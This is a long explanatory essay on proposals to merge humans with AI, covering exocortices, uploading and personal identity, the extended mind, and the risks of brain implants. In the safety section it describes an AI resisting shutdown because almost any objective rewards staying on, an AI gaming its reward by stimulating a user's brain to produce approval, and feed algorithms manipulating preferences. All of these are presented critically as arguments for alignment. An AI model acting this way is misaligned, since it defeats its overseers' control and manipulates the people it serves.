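They prefer to give each person an *exocortex*, an artificial extension of the cortex that works with the rest of the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work with each other. It resembles Kurzweil's plan for extra cortex in the cloud, but they explain in more detail how it would become part of a mind. Their explanation relies on biased competition, a theory of attention. Each area of the cortex receives input it could interpret in several ways, and signals from neighbouring areas help determine which interpretation wins. Someone who hears a faint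 sound at night might take it for wind or a voice. If the visual areas have picked out a figure in the dark, their signals tip the balance towards the voice. In this way, many areas settle on the same object, and the person attends to it.

An exocortex would join this process if it followed the same rule and had enough connections for each side to shift the other's balance. The cortex has to learn what signals from its neighbours mean, so the two would need at least days, and more likely months or years, to grow together. Two people who had each done this could then link their exocortices through a standard interface and send each other images, tastes or abstract ideas as patterns of neural activity. Like a shared language, the interface would be slow to learn but would then work straight away with anyone else who had learned it. An exocortex might also keep several streams of attention separate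 while storing what is learned in each in a shared memory.

The proposal depends on three assumptions about the cortex.

The first is that all areas of the cortex run variations of one algorithm, so engineers would not have to copy hundreds of different ones. Some evidence supports this. When researchers rerouted signals from young animals' eyes to the area that normally handles hearing, that area developed visual representations. Adults can learn to see in a limited way through a device that presses patterns onto the tongue. But neuroscientists disagree about how uniform the cortex is, and an adult whose colour area is damaged may lose colour vision permanently.

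The second assumption, that scientists already understand fairly well how the cortex processes information and directs attention, looks optimistic. Simulations of biased competition reproduce many features of attention, but nobody can yet faithfully emulate even a worm.

The third is that the cortex can move knowledge from one area to another, as it seems to do when memories that form in the hippocampus gradually settle in the cortex. Nobody has shown that knowledge could move this way from living tissue into a machine.

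Even if the technology worked, the members' goals might conflict. Two people who both want communism might merge and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Merging would also expose each person's secrets and any that others had trusted them to keep. Among emulations, an enemy could build a flawed mind and send it to join a rival group.

Emulated minds would face strong pressure to merge. If the best worker in a profession were a tenth of a percent better than the next and agreed to unlimited copying, employers might fill every post with that worker's copies. Minds that didn't care about preserving their separate identity could gain a similar advantage by merging freely, and Sotala and Valpola think such minds might come to dominate.

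A group mind of living brains would face the same delay that limits other mergers, because its members would still think at the speed of neurons. It could make human teams much better at sharing what they know, but copies of an AI model already share everything the model learned in training.

### A new mind from half-finished brain science

Emulating a person requires a scan of that person's brain and knowledge of the general rules by which brains work and learn. A developer of neuromorphic AI could skip the scan and build a network that follows the general rules, starting it with random connections and letting it learn from experience or data, much as developers train AI today.

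The general knowledge would not have to be complete either. A slightly wrong learning rule would matter less than in an emulation, because a new mind has no original to diverge from. Its developers could use any learning rule that works, even if it differs from the brain's, and replace one that fails. Researchers trying to copy a person could therefore make a new mind possible years before they succeeded.

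An exocortex would run into the same problem even sooner. Its makers would first have to build artificial cortex that learns and directs attention as real cortex does, and that device would be a neuromorphic AI before anyone connected it to a person. If Sotala and Valpola are right that one algorithm carries out most of the cortex's functions, AI developers would need to copy only that algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares worry similarly about partial knowledge of how the brain stores beliefs and skills.

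Some of this transfer is deliberate. Kagan and colleagues list informing machine learning among the possible uses of their neurons. Developers may also be able to use findings that neuroscientists would regard as incomplete, because an engineer who wanted to imitate the brain's responses might not need to know how the brain works. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether large AI models that predict those responses will help them understand the brain.

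### Bostrom's worry about neuromorphic AI

Bostrom argues that neuromorphic AI could have neither the safety advantages of emulation nor those of AI designed from clear principles. Emulation is attractive because people have long experience of how human minds behave, and because a faithful copy of a decent person would keep that person's values. Engineers who designed an AI from clear principles could build it to be understood. A neuromorphic AI, assembled from pieces of brain science, would have no particular person's values, and its designers might not know why the parts they had copied worked. Research on emulation could produce such an AI along the way, so *Superintelligence 27* lists low concern about neuromorphic AI as one of the conditions that favour promoting emulation.

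One reply is that developers could make use of a likeness to the brain. Part of people's concern for each other seems to come from the brain's inherited motives rather than from teaching. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, is trying to work out how the brain produces social motives such as compassion, in the hope that developers could build something similar into a machine. If he succeeded, neuromorphic AI could have a human-like concern for others without being a copy of anyone.

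This is still a research programme, and no one has a design known to work. The social instincts that make people kind can also make them jealous, vengeful or hungry for status, and *Superintelligence 27* notes that human nature may not be a desirable template. Developers would have to separate the motives they wanted from the rest, then check that those motives still led to good behaviour in a mind with no childhood and perhaps no body.

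The other reply is that Bostrom compares neuromorphic AI with a kind of AI that companies aren't building. Today's leading systems are trained networks that are often opaque even to their developers. A neuromorphic AI in software would be opaque too, but engineers could record every signal in it, as they can in an ordinary network but not in a living brain. So it might be no harder to analyse than today's leading systems.

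This reply is convincing that neuromorphic AI is no worse than other systems, but that offers little comfort, because those systems are also hard to understand. Still, the reply makes the transfer of knowledge from brain research less alarming than when Bostrom wrote in 2014. AI companies have advanced quickly without a detailed understanding of the brain, so a new finding from neuroscience would probably add little to the danger as long as their present methods keep working.

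For emulated people to arrive first, governments would need to halt conventional AI development while letting work on emulation continue. The worry would then return in full. Emulation laboratories would have large computers, detailed knowledge of how brains learn and little competition, and the halt would leave them free to train neuromorphic AI.

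## Would a person survive the merger?

A person who merged with machines to keep pace with them would gain little if they did not survive the process. Anyone considering a merger would want to know whether the result would be conscious, be the same person, and still care about the same things. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. For example, an identical twin is conscious but is a different person, and a religious convert is the same person but cares about different things.

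Ruth, a hypothetical woman, has a brain with 86 billion neurons. Over 100 months, tiny machines replace them one at a time, at about 330 a second, with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. Engineers then run the artificial brain 100 times faster, and later enlarge it with parts that no human brain has had. Nobody can do any of this today, but gradual uploading followed by enhancement would involve these steps.

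### Would Ruth still be conscious?

Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Biological theorists think it needs living tissue. Chalmers (1995) defends a precise version of functionalism in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He describes a system's functional organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on outside inputs. He argues that two systems have the same kind of experience if their organisation matches in enough detail to fix how they would behave in any situation. He grants that an unconscious duplicate of a person is conceivable, but thinks the laws of nature rule it out.

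Chalmers starts by supposing the opposite, that the fully artificial Ruth feels nothing. Her experience must then have either stopped suddenly or faded during the 100 months. If it stopped suddenly, replacing one neuron switched off her experience, and swapping that neuron back and forth would switch it on and off. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law of nature with such a jump, so he next considers fading.

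Halfway through the fading, Ruth watches a basketball game. The bright red shirts look pale pink to her, and the roar of the crowd sounds like a distant rumble. But all her parts work as before, so she still says that the shirts are bright and the noise is deafening, and she seems to believe it. She is awake, rational and attentive, but wrong about nearly everything she is experiencing. When people fall asleep, their experience also fades, but so do their abilities. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that Ruth's experience never faded.

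The philosopher John Searle imagined the halfway stage differently. Ruth would realise that she was going blind and want to cry out, but would hear her own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that her panic would have to happen somewhere in her brain. Her remaining neurons and the artificial parts are doing exactly what her original neurons would have done, so no activity is left over to make up the thought "I can't see".

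He uses a second argument to show that her experience would also keep its character. Suppose that the artificial Ruth sees blue where the living Ruth saw red. If surgeons replaced a tenth of her brain at a time, at least one of the ten steps would have to change the colour noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue. The surgeons could install the artificial version of that tenth beside the living one, with a switch between them. Each flip would change the colour she saw as she looked at an apple, but she would notice nothing.

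Biological theorists can reply that suitable artificial parts may be impossible. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen notes that Chalmers's principle could be true even if only systems made of neurons and similar cells are conscious, because the laws of nature may not let other materials have the right organisation. Chalmers accepts that his argument doesn't apply to a part that can't do a neuron's job. So even if his principle is true, Ruth could stop being conscious, because her surgeons would have to use whatever parts they could make.

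A more direct reply is that a rational person may be badly wrong about her own experience. Anyone who doubts that the fully artificial Ruth is conscious already distrusts her reports of experience, and has no obvious reason to trust them when she is half artificial. Chalmers points out that people known to make such large errors, like blind patients who insist they can see, have damaged reasoning, while Ruth's is intact. But all the evidence that sound reasoning goes with accurate reports comes from living brains.

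Chalmers has the stronger argument, because his opponents have to accept either a sudden jump or a strange kind of error. But no experiment could confirm that he is right, because Ruth would report that nothing had changed whichever side was correct, as Chalmers himself expects. In 2010 he predicted that most people would stop doubting once they had friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behaved normally. They probably would, but normal behaviour wouldn't settle the question, since both sides expect it.

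The argument also covers only the replacement stage. A faster Ruth would go through the same states in the same order, but an enlarged Ruth would be organised unlike any living brain. If artificial parts can support consciousness at all, she would probably be conscious too. It would be harder to tell whether the new parts added to her experience or worked unconsciously, as much of an ordinary brain does.

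### Would she be the same person?

A molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Ruth would have the same kind of experience without being her. If someone killed Ruth and spared the duplicate, Ruth would be dead. So even proof that the artificial brain was conscious would not establish whose consciousness it was.

Philosophers disagree about what has to continue for a person to survive. The table applies four views to Ruth and compares slow replacement with a scan that copies her brain into a computer.

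| View | What must continue | Slow replacement | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that leaves the brain alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | The living brain or body | Ruth dies | Ruth dies | Only the living woman is Ruth |
| Psychological | Memories and character, with each stage causing the next | Ruth survives | Ruth survives, on most versions | Both have a claim to be Ruth |
| Pattern | The organisation of her mind, described as a program | Ruth survives | Ruth survives | Both are Ruth |
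| Pattern on an unbroken path | The same organisation, moving continuously through space and time | Ruth survives | Ruth dies | Only the living woman is Ruth |

In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 34% favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17% a biological one. Asked about a teleporter that rebuilds a traveller out of new matter, 38% thought the traveller would survive and 31% thought the traveller would die. In the 2020 survey, which included a question about uploading, about twice as many respondents thought the person would die as thought the person would survive.

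Many supporters of merger hold the pattern view. Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts while the molecules change. The philosopher Susan Schneider criticises this view in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an extract in Nautilus from her book *Artificial You*. She uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, whose hero, Jake Sullivan, has an inoperable brain tumour. He pays a company to scan his brain and run the copy in an android, expecting to wake up as the android. Instead he gets up from the scanner still ill. The android takes his possessions and legal identity, and he goes to live out his days in a colony on the moon.

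On the pattern view, the man on the moon and the android are both Jake, so they must be the same person. But they can't be, because only one of them is dying. Schneider concludes that having Jake's pattern is not enough to be Jake. She considers also requiring that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. Under that requirement, only the man on the moon is Jake, and a scan never transfers anyone to a computer, even if it destroys the original brain. In an earlier interview with Nautilus, she called uploading suicide.

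A defender of uploading could say that the android is Jake only if nobody else has a better claim to be him. The android would then be Jake if the man had died in the scanner, but not if he had lived. Jake's survival would depend on what happened to somebody else, which is hard to accept.

### Parfit: survival without identity

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that people should care less about which future person is identical to them. He imagined surgeons moving the two halves of someone's brain into separate bodies, each half keeping her memories and character. If only one transplant worked, most people would say she had survived. It would be odd if the success of the second transplant killed her. Yet she can't be identical to two people. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological connection to someone in the future, and that she could have this connection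 to both people.

If Parfit is right, a scan could give Ruth most of what she wants from survival, whether or not the copy is strictly her. This removes the contradiction in Jake's story, but some difficulties remain. Both Ruths would remember buying the same house, and the law would have to decide who owned it. If the living Ruth woke beside her copy and learned that the clinic was about to destroy her body, she would probably feel that she was about to die. Parfit could call this feeling a mistake, and it is weak evidence against him because evolution would have given people a strong fear of bodily death whatever the truth about identity.

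### Does going slowly help?

Slow replacement avoids the problem of two copies because there is only ever one Ruth. Chalmers used slow replacement in 2010 to argue that people could survive uploading. After the first month, with 1% of her brain replaced, Ruth is surely still Ruth. Each month she is likewise the same person she was the month before, so Ruth after 100 months is the person who began. Anyone who denies this has to name a month in which she died. With smaller steps, they would have to name a single neuron whose replacement killed her, but ordinary people lose neurons without dying.

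A critic can answer that survival comes in degrees, so that Ruth dies a little each month. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might then be killing everyone too. This reply works well against anyone who thinks a person must keep the same atoms. It works less well against biological theorists, because the ordinary process replaces matter within cells that stay alive, whereas Ruth's machines replace the cells themselves.

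Chalmers then speeds the process up. Over ten hours, the machines would replace about 2.4 million neurons a second, and it is hard to see why that should kill Ruth if 330 a second would not. At the limit, they would replace every neuron at once, which amounts to the scan that destroys the brain. Critics can reject this last step. Most people think a ship whose planks are replaced over several years is still the same ship, but a replica built from scratch is a new one. Chalmers was reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival and unsure about a destructive scan.

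None of this shows that Ruth survives when the engineers enlarge her mind, because her psychology may change. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines someone who adds a memory chip, then years later a chip that connects her to the internet, and then one enhancement after another. "At what point will you even be you?" she asks. According to Futurism, she has warned that merging the brain with AI could amount to "suicide for the human mind".

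Suppose each year's upgrades preserve 95% of the memories, habits and traits Ruth had the year before. If the losses fall at random, after 50 years she keeps 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of what she started with. She changes only slightly each year but ends up with little in common with the original Ruth. Chalmers thinks the original person survives if every stage is reasonably continuous with the one before. Schneider thinks people could lose something essential without knowing it. There is no accepted theory of how much a person can lose and remain the same person, so Ruth would be safer with upgrades that add abilities without changing her existing memories and character.

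Kitamura assumes that added living tissue threatens identity and that machine parts of any size do not. On a psychological view, the material matters less than what an addition does to the person's memories and character. A machine that rewrote Ruth's memories would be a greater threat than tissue that improved her hearing.

### Why Chalmers would still choose integration

Chalmers saw four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superintelligent machines: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, people would have little or no contact with the machines, which he compared to cutting oneself off from other cultures and their technology. Under inferiority, people would live alongside machines that thought enormously faster, and he worried that human lives would lose much of their significance. He preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent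 themselves, ideally by gradual uploading followed by enhancement.

He quickly dismisses inferiority, though he allows that it would be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else. But people already lead good lives while knowing that others surpass them at nearly everything they do. Integration is also a good outcome for Ruth only if she survives it. If Schneider's fears are justified, integration would mean extinction for Ruth, followed by a successor who remembers being her.

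The philosopher Nicholas Agar regards uploading as a bad bet. A society able to upload Ruth could probably also keep her living body healthy for a very long time, so refusing would not mean an early death. Suppose that this long human life is worth 1 to her, a merged life is worth *V*, and her chance of surviving the merger is *p*. If death is worth nothing, merging is the better bet only when

*p* × *V* > 1.

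At even odds of survival, the merged life would have to be more than twice as good as the human one. Slow replacement might raise *p*. But Agar also has reason to think *V* is lower than supporters of merger expect, because Ruth has to judge the merged life by the values she has now.

### Would she keep what she cares about?

Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which would keep people within or close to the present human range. He objects to radical enhancement far beyond that range because he thinks it would change how people value most of their experiences and achievements. Suppose Ruth loves crosswords, her choir and long talks with her sister. If her mind became thousands of times more capable, she would solve a crossword at a glance and might find her sister as limited as adults find a two-year-old. These things are good for Ruth now partly because they suit her present abilities. The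 enhanced Ruth might be delighted with the change, but Agar doesn't think her later approval gives Ruth a reason to go ahead, because the process that took away her old values also produced the approval.

The obvious reply is that growing up also changes a person's values. A seven-year-old may love dinosaurs and see no point in romance, and twenty years later she may feel the reverse. Few people would say she should have kept her childhood values. So a change of values is not always a loss, even if the earlier self can't understand it.

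Agar's defenders can point out that a child's values are still forming, and that the adults around her have been through the same change and can tell her how it turned out. Nobody can yet do that for Ruth. She also has commitments to other people that a child doesn't. The comparison with growing up therefore shows that deep change isn't always bad, but it gives Ruth no reason to choose a change she can't foresee. She could reduce the risk by enlarging her mind in small steps, living with each for a year, and going back if she regretted it. But she would go back only if she had kept enough of her old values to want to.

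Thinking faster could separate Ruth from what she values, even if nothing else about her mind changed. At 100 times human speed, a ten-minute phone call with her sister would feel almost 17 hours long, and a year of her sister's life would feel like a century. Ruth could slow down for the call, but then she would fall behind the machines, and she merged with them to keep up.

### Are people's tools already part of their minds?

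Ruth's case starts with a mind inside a skull. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that minds already extend beyond the skull. One example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit, so the button helps them think. If a brain implant turned the shape, people would readily call the process thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the head.

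Clark and Chalmers extend their argument to beliefs with the example of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. A woman called Inga recalls that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the address before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because his notebook plays the same role for him that memory plays for her. In a critical examination of their argument, Brie Gertler calls this claim about beliefs its more contentious part.

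They don't count everything that people look up as belief. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes four conditions that Otto's notebook meets:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He accepted the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

If Clark and Chalmers are right, Ruth would not lose a memory just because it moved into a device, and using a brain implant would continue what people have long done with pen and paper. That makes merger less strange, but it doesn't show that Ruth would stay conscious, because Clark and Chalmers allow that experience may depend on the brain alone.

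Andy Clark has since applied the idea to generative AI. *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) argues that it is human nature to build thinking systems out of brains and other resources, and that people should judge the threats and promises of AI with this in mind. In an interview quoted by Downes, Clark says he expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI, as long as the outside information is properly integrated with what they already know. According to New Scientist, he also worries that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if those services fail.

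An AI assistant that stored Ruth's own notes and retrieved them when she needed them could meet all four of Otto's conditions. A chatbot that composes a new answer does not meet the last, because she has never considered that answer before. She would also be unwise to accept it automatically, since chatbots make mistakes. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) introduces a separate term for generative AI that takes part while someone is drawing or writing, and discusses the risk that the result will be less authentically the person's own. An AI that finishes Ruth's sentence may influence what she means, which Otto's notebook never does for him.

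The four conditions also provide a test of Altman's claim that the merge has already begun. His examples of phones, social media feeds and search engines show that people depend on technology and that it influences them. Neither is enough for a merger, since a passenger depends on a pilot without sharing the pilot's mind, and an advertisement can change what someone wants without becoming part of their thinking.

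A social media feed is constantly available, but it mostly shows people things they have never seen before, let alone accepted. Altman finds the algorithms hard to resist, and he writes that they optimise for what their creators tell them to. Otto, by contrast, doesn't have to resist his notebook. When someone struggles against what a device is designed to make them do, the two are behaving as separate agents with different aims.

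The extended mind supports a weaker claim, that people have been joining their thinking to tools for thousands of years. But that kind of merger began with writing, long before the smartphone, and it is no evidence that people can keep pace with machines. If location doesn't decide what belongs to a mind, then putting an AI inside Ruth's skull would not by itself make its conclusions hers. Like Otto's notes, they would have to fit with what she already believed and serve her purposes.

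## What are the risks of a merger, and would it make advanced AI safer?

Many supporters recommend a merger mainly for safety, because they expect an AI that is part of people to be less dangerous than one that competes with them. Altman gives the best-known version of this argument. He writes that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so he wants "one team" whose members all care about each other's well-being. Without a merger, he thinks, humans will be the "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control) for digital intelligence and will fade into a side branch of evolution.

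### Testing the one-team argument

Altman makes the argument in a few sentences, but it needs five steps:

1. Somebody will build superhuman AI, whatever anyone else decides.
2. The AI will want to be dominant, as humans do.
3. Only one of them can be, so they will fight, and humans will probably lose.
4. Merging makes humans and AI one team.
5. Members of one team care about each other, so they don't fight.

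Altman argues that AI can't be stopped because scientific advances eventually happen if physics allows them. That may be true over centuries, but it is weak evidence about the next twenty years. He also ends by calling for worldwide coordination, which would be pointless if nobody could influence what happens. If governments can delay superhuman AI, people have options besides merging.

The claim that AI will want dominance is better founded than it sounds. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains that a machine doesn't need human-like ambition to resist its makers. Almost any objective gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Altman is therefore right to expect trouble from a badly designed AI. But on Russell's account the trouble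 comes from the AI's objective, so humans and AI could live together peacefully as separate species if the AI had a good one.

Greater intelligence would not correct a bad objective. Russell cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a self-driving car doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

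Connecting an AI to a person's brain would make it more effective at pursuing its existing objective, but would not correct that objective. Suppose engineers link Ruth to an AI built to raise a company's profits. The new information about her would help the AI predict what she will want and what she will object to, but its objective would still be profit. If the developers had built the AI to pursue what Ruth wants, the same information would help it serve her.

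Developers would therefore have to make the link safe by first solving alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. A misaligned AI is more dangerous through an implant than through a keyboard, because it can act directly on the user's brain. For example, an AI that earns a reward whenever Ruth's brain shows approval might learn to produce that approval by stimulating her brain. Russell describes a milder case that has already happened, in which social-media algorithms learned to get more clicks by manipulating people's preferences.

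Even a perfectly safe merger would protect people only from the AIs that took part in it. Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2008 chapter that a strategy most people follow works only if the few who don't can't cause a global catastrophe. Suppose 100 companies each run one AI, and each AI has an independent 1% chance of becoming dangerous. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If half of these AIs merged with people and became completely safe, the chance would still be about 40%. The unmerged AIs would also be faster, because a merged system would have to wait for its brain, which would limit its overall speed (Amdahl's law).

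Merged people could also fight each other, just as humans have fought wars despite belonging to one species. Altman's team would stay at peace because its members care about everyone else, but he doesn't explain how electrodes or friendship with a chatbot would produce that care. If the leaders of two hostile governments merged with AI, the governments would still be hostile, and both would have better weapons.

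The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticises Altman and other technologists for assuming that a merger would produce ever more beings. It uses science fiction to argue that people under pressure from advanced technology might prefer to combine into fewer minds, in the extreme case only one. Novels are weak evidence of what people would do, but the commentary identifies a real ambiguity in "one team". The phrase could describe a single combined mind, which would be the surest way to end conflict between people but would leave most of them no longer existing.

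### Could a link help with alignment?

The best reply in favour of a merger is that a link between humans and AI could make alignment easier, even if it can't replace it. Strad, a technology worker who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that anchoring a superintelligence to human thoughts and desires might instil human values in it more firmly than programming could. Strad calls this speculation, but it contains two ideas that deserve separate answers.

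One argument that a merger would make AI safer is that an AI which is part of a person shares that person's interests. If the AI stops working when the person dies, it has a reason to keep them alive. But a prisoner's guards may have the same reason, and depending on a person's brain gives the AI no reason to keep that person free or happy. This dependence also gives a capable AI a reason to find a way to work without the person.

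The other idea is more promising. Russell thinks fixed objectives are dangerous partly because people can't specify what they want completely and correctly. Brain signals might reveal some of what they leave out. For example, Ruth might approve a plan for her mother's care while feeling uneasy about it, and an AI that detected the unease could ask her about it before acting. These signals would help only an AI built to learn and respect her wishes. It would also need to tell a passing temptation from a considered wish, since people often don't want others to act on their first reaction.

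Researchers could test this idea without a merger. They could train one AI on what volunteers say and do, train another on the same data plus recordings of their brain activity, and see which better predicts the choices the volunteers still endorse a month later. If the recordings did not improve the predictions, the best safety argument for a closer link would be much weaker.

Another proposal is to implant a nearly blank accessory cortex instead of connecting a ready-made AI. The implant would gradually fill with the person's own memories and thoughts, and engineers would improve it in small steps so that the person had time to adjust. *How Humans Will Achieve Immortality by Transcending Biology* proposes this in response to the worry that an implant could become a parasite that takes over a person's brain while imitating them.

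An accessory cortex avoids the main difficulty with the one-team argument because it never had goals of its own to bring into the merger. But it loses much of the speed that made merger attractive, since it would learn through one person's life, while companies can train an ordinary AI on vast amounts of data in months. If its learning rules were slightly wrong, it could also drift away from the person, as an emulation could.

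### Surgery as a sign of an earlier mistake

Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* discusses an essay in which the neuroscientist Christof Koch argues that brain-enhancing technologies will be essential to avoid a dystopian future. Koch doesn't think magnetic stimulation from outside the head will be enough. He wants devices that record and control individual neurons, which for now requires surgery.

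In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell objects that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake earlier. He thinks the mistake was building machines that pursue fixed objectives. If he is right, the sensible response is to build different machines, which would protect everyone, including people who can't have surgery or don't want it.

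A supporter of merger can reply that someone else may make the mistake anyway, so people need protection from it, just as they install smoke alarms in case someone starts a fire. This reply depends on an implant protecting its user from a misaligned AI, and nobody has explained how it would do so. An implant connected to the AI in question would increase the user's exposure to it. Merge Labs hopes to avoid surgery inside the brain, which would make the procedure less drastic but would not correct the earlier mistake that Russell describes.

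### An enhanced mind that goes wrong

Doctors have already seen changes of mood and character in patients with electrodes deep in the brain. Some people with Parkinson's disease have become manic or unusually impulsive when the current affected the wrong circuits, and adjusting the current has often helped. Their devices were designed to treat movement, whereas a device designed to alter thinking would target the circuits for judgement and motivation.

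When Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that an upgrade could drive someone insane, he was writing about much larger changes. He expected the danger to grow as enhancements took the brain further from its natural design. He also thought that an insane person much cleverer than any unenhanced human would endanger the whole world, for instance by building a self-improving AI. He recognised that enhancing humans has an advantage, since a kind person starts out with all the moral complexity that AI developers struggle to specify. But the brain did not evolve with safety margins for redesign, while engineers could in principle build them into an AI.

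Ordinary people would also find it hard to tell when an enhanced person had gone wrong. If Ruth said after an upgrade that everyone was wrong about something important, she might be ill or right. Her friends could check a small claim, but perhaps not an argument that only a superhuman mind could follow. Enlarging a mind in small steps would help, because people only slightly less capable than Ruth could judge each step.

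Enhancement might also change the values of someone who stays sane. A person who can outthink every critic has less need to listen to anyone, and less experience of the problems other people face. This is a forecast based on how power affects ordinary humans, since there are no enhanced people to study.

### Attack and manipulation through an implant

An attacker might be able to access an implant that has a wireless connection. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because a nearby attacker could have exploited security flaws in them to drain the battery or change the heart's pacing. The agency knew of no patients harmed this way. The case shows that medical implants can have serious security flaws, but not that anyone has attacked a brain implant.

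The harm an attacker could do depends on the device. With a speech implant that only reads brain activity, they could steal what the user says or change the implant's output. Either would be serious for someone like Harrell, who relies on his implant to talk to his family and do his job. With a device that writes to the brain, they could also cause pain, confusion or perhaps a seizure. Planting a specific belief would be far harder, because nobody can read the format in which the brain stores beliefs. Any advance that let an implant teach its user a fact would remove that protection.

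The company that makes the implant may be a greater danger than a criminal, since it has legitimate access. It could use a routine update to change what the device recommends or suppresses. If the implant's output feels like the user's own thoughts, the user may never notice the change.

In Kitamura's model, this problem grows as AI improves, because AI ability rises exponentially while the brain sets a fixed ceiling on how much an implant user can weigh up and consent to. If the ceiling is eight times the ability of an unaided brain and AI ability doubles every year, AI that starts level with the unaided brain will reach the ceiling in three years. After that, an implant user can keep up only by accepting conclusions that they can't properly evaluate. These figures are illustrative, but even if the ceiling were 1,000 times the ability of an unaided brain, AI would reach it in about ten years.

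### Loss of mental privacy

As brain implants record from more neurons, they also pick up information their users never meant to share. Consumer devices worn outside the skull record less, but many more people can buy them. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, cites headbands that measure the brain's electrical activity as an example, and warns that companies can also infer emotions without measuring the brain, from eye movements, heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance. Investment in neurotechnology rose by 700% between 2014 and 2021, according to Smedley (2025).

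Old brain recordings could become more revealing as decoders improve. A company might store a user's neural signals to improve cursor control, then analyse them again years later. The user would have agreed to share cursor movements, but the new analysis might reveal an illness or an attraction to a colleague. If the recordings leaked, the user couldn't replace them as they could a password.

Current technology is far from general mind-reading, since even the best speech decoders need a cooperative user. The privacy risk from existing devices is mainly that they could reveal moods, attention and attempted speech. A merged person would face a much greater risk, because a link that could share thoughts could also record them.

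### Pressure to adopt

People might get an implant because others have one, even if everyone would prefer that nobody had one. Suppose ten equally good workers compete for a promotion worth $100,000. Each has a 10% chance, worth $10,000 on average. An implant doubles a worker's chance relative to each rival, and its price, pain and risk are together as bad as losing $4,000.

| What the other nine do | Value of refusing | Value of getting the implant |
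|---|---|---|
| None has an implant | $10,000 | $14,182 |
| All have an implant | $5,263 | $6,000 |

Whatever the others do, each worker does better with the implant. If all ten get one, their chances return to 10% and each is $4,000 worse off than if nobody had. The implants might make the workers more productive, which would benefit the employer or its customers. But the workers would not have chosen freely in any ordinary sense, even though nobody ordered them to have surgery.

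UNESCO warns about the same kind of pressure from existing technology. Sensors that detect tiredness can make lorry drivers safer, but they can also let employers monitor workers' mental states and discriminate against those who refuse to use them. No large group of healthy workers yet faces pressure to accept brain surgery, because current implants offer them no advantage. That pressure would begin only if a device passed an enhancement test, which no implant has yet done.

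### Who would be able to merge?

In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (The Nation, 2026), the philosopher Émile Torres asks who would own the computers that digital minds ran on, and whether billionaires and poor people would have the same chance to merge. Torres argues that technology's richest men "will never permit the masses to join them", and points to their gated communities, private bunkers and plans to leave for Mars as evidence.

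Such habits show that some rich people like to live apart from others, but not that they would refuse paying customers. Companies have usually made more money by selling phones and computers to billions of people than by keeping them exclusive. Ownership is a harder problem. A person who lives entirely as software would depend on whoever owns the hardware to keep running. The owner could raise the rent, slow them down or switch them off, even if the merger were cheap and open to everyone.

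A lasting divide could also arise without anyone intending it. If an enhancement raises its users' incomes, they can afford the next one sooner, which raises their incomes again. Falling prices would help poorer people get each enhancement eventually, but by then the rich might have a better one. This process has had a limit with past technologies, because a second phone, for example, adds little to the first. Enhancements that improve the ability to earn and invent might not have such a limit.

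Torres also distinguishes technologies that improve people's lives as humans, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, from those that would replace humans with a new species. Many supporters of merger would accept the distinction but deny that replacement is bad if everyone chooses it. Torres replies that most people will have no choice. The article quotes Kurzweil's warning that those who don't upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". If Kurzweil is right, people who refused a merger would eventually lose any say in a world run by those who accepted it.

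### Competition that removes the human part

A merged system could lose its human part without anyone attacking or mistreating it. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores this possibility by applying natural selection to minds that can copy and edit themselves. An uploaded worker might replace one part of their mind, such as planning, with a standard module that did the job more cheaply. After enough replacements, the worker could still be efficient but no longer conscious. Employers would have no reason to object, since they pay for the work. Selection might also eliminate humour, play and friendship if they took time without raising output. Bostrom thought that preventing this might require a single world authority able to restrain competition.

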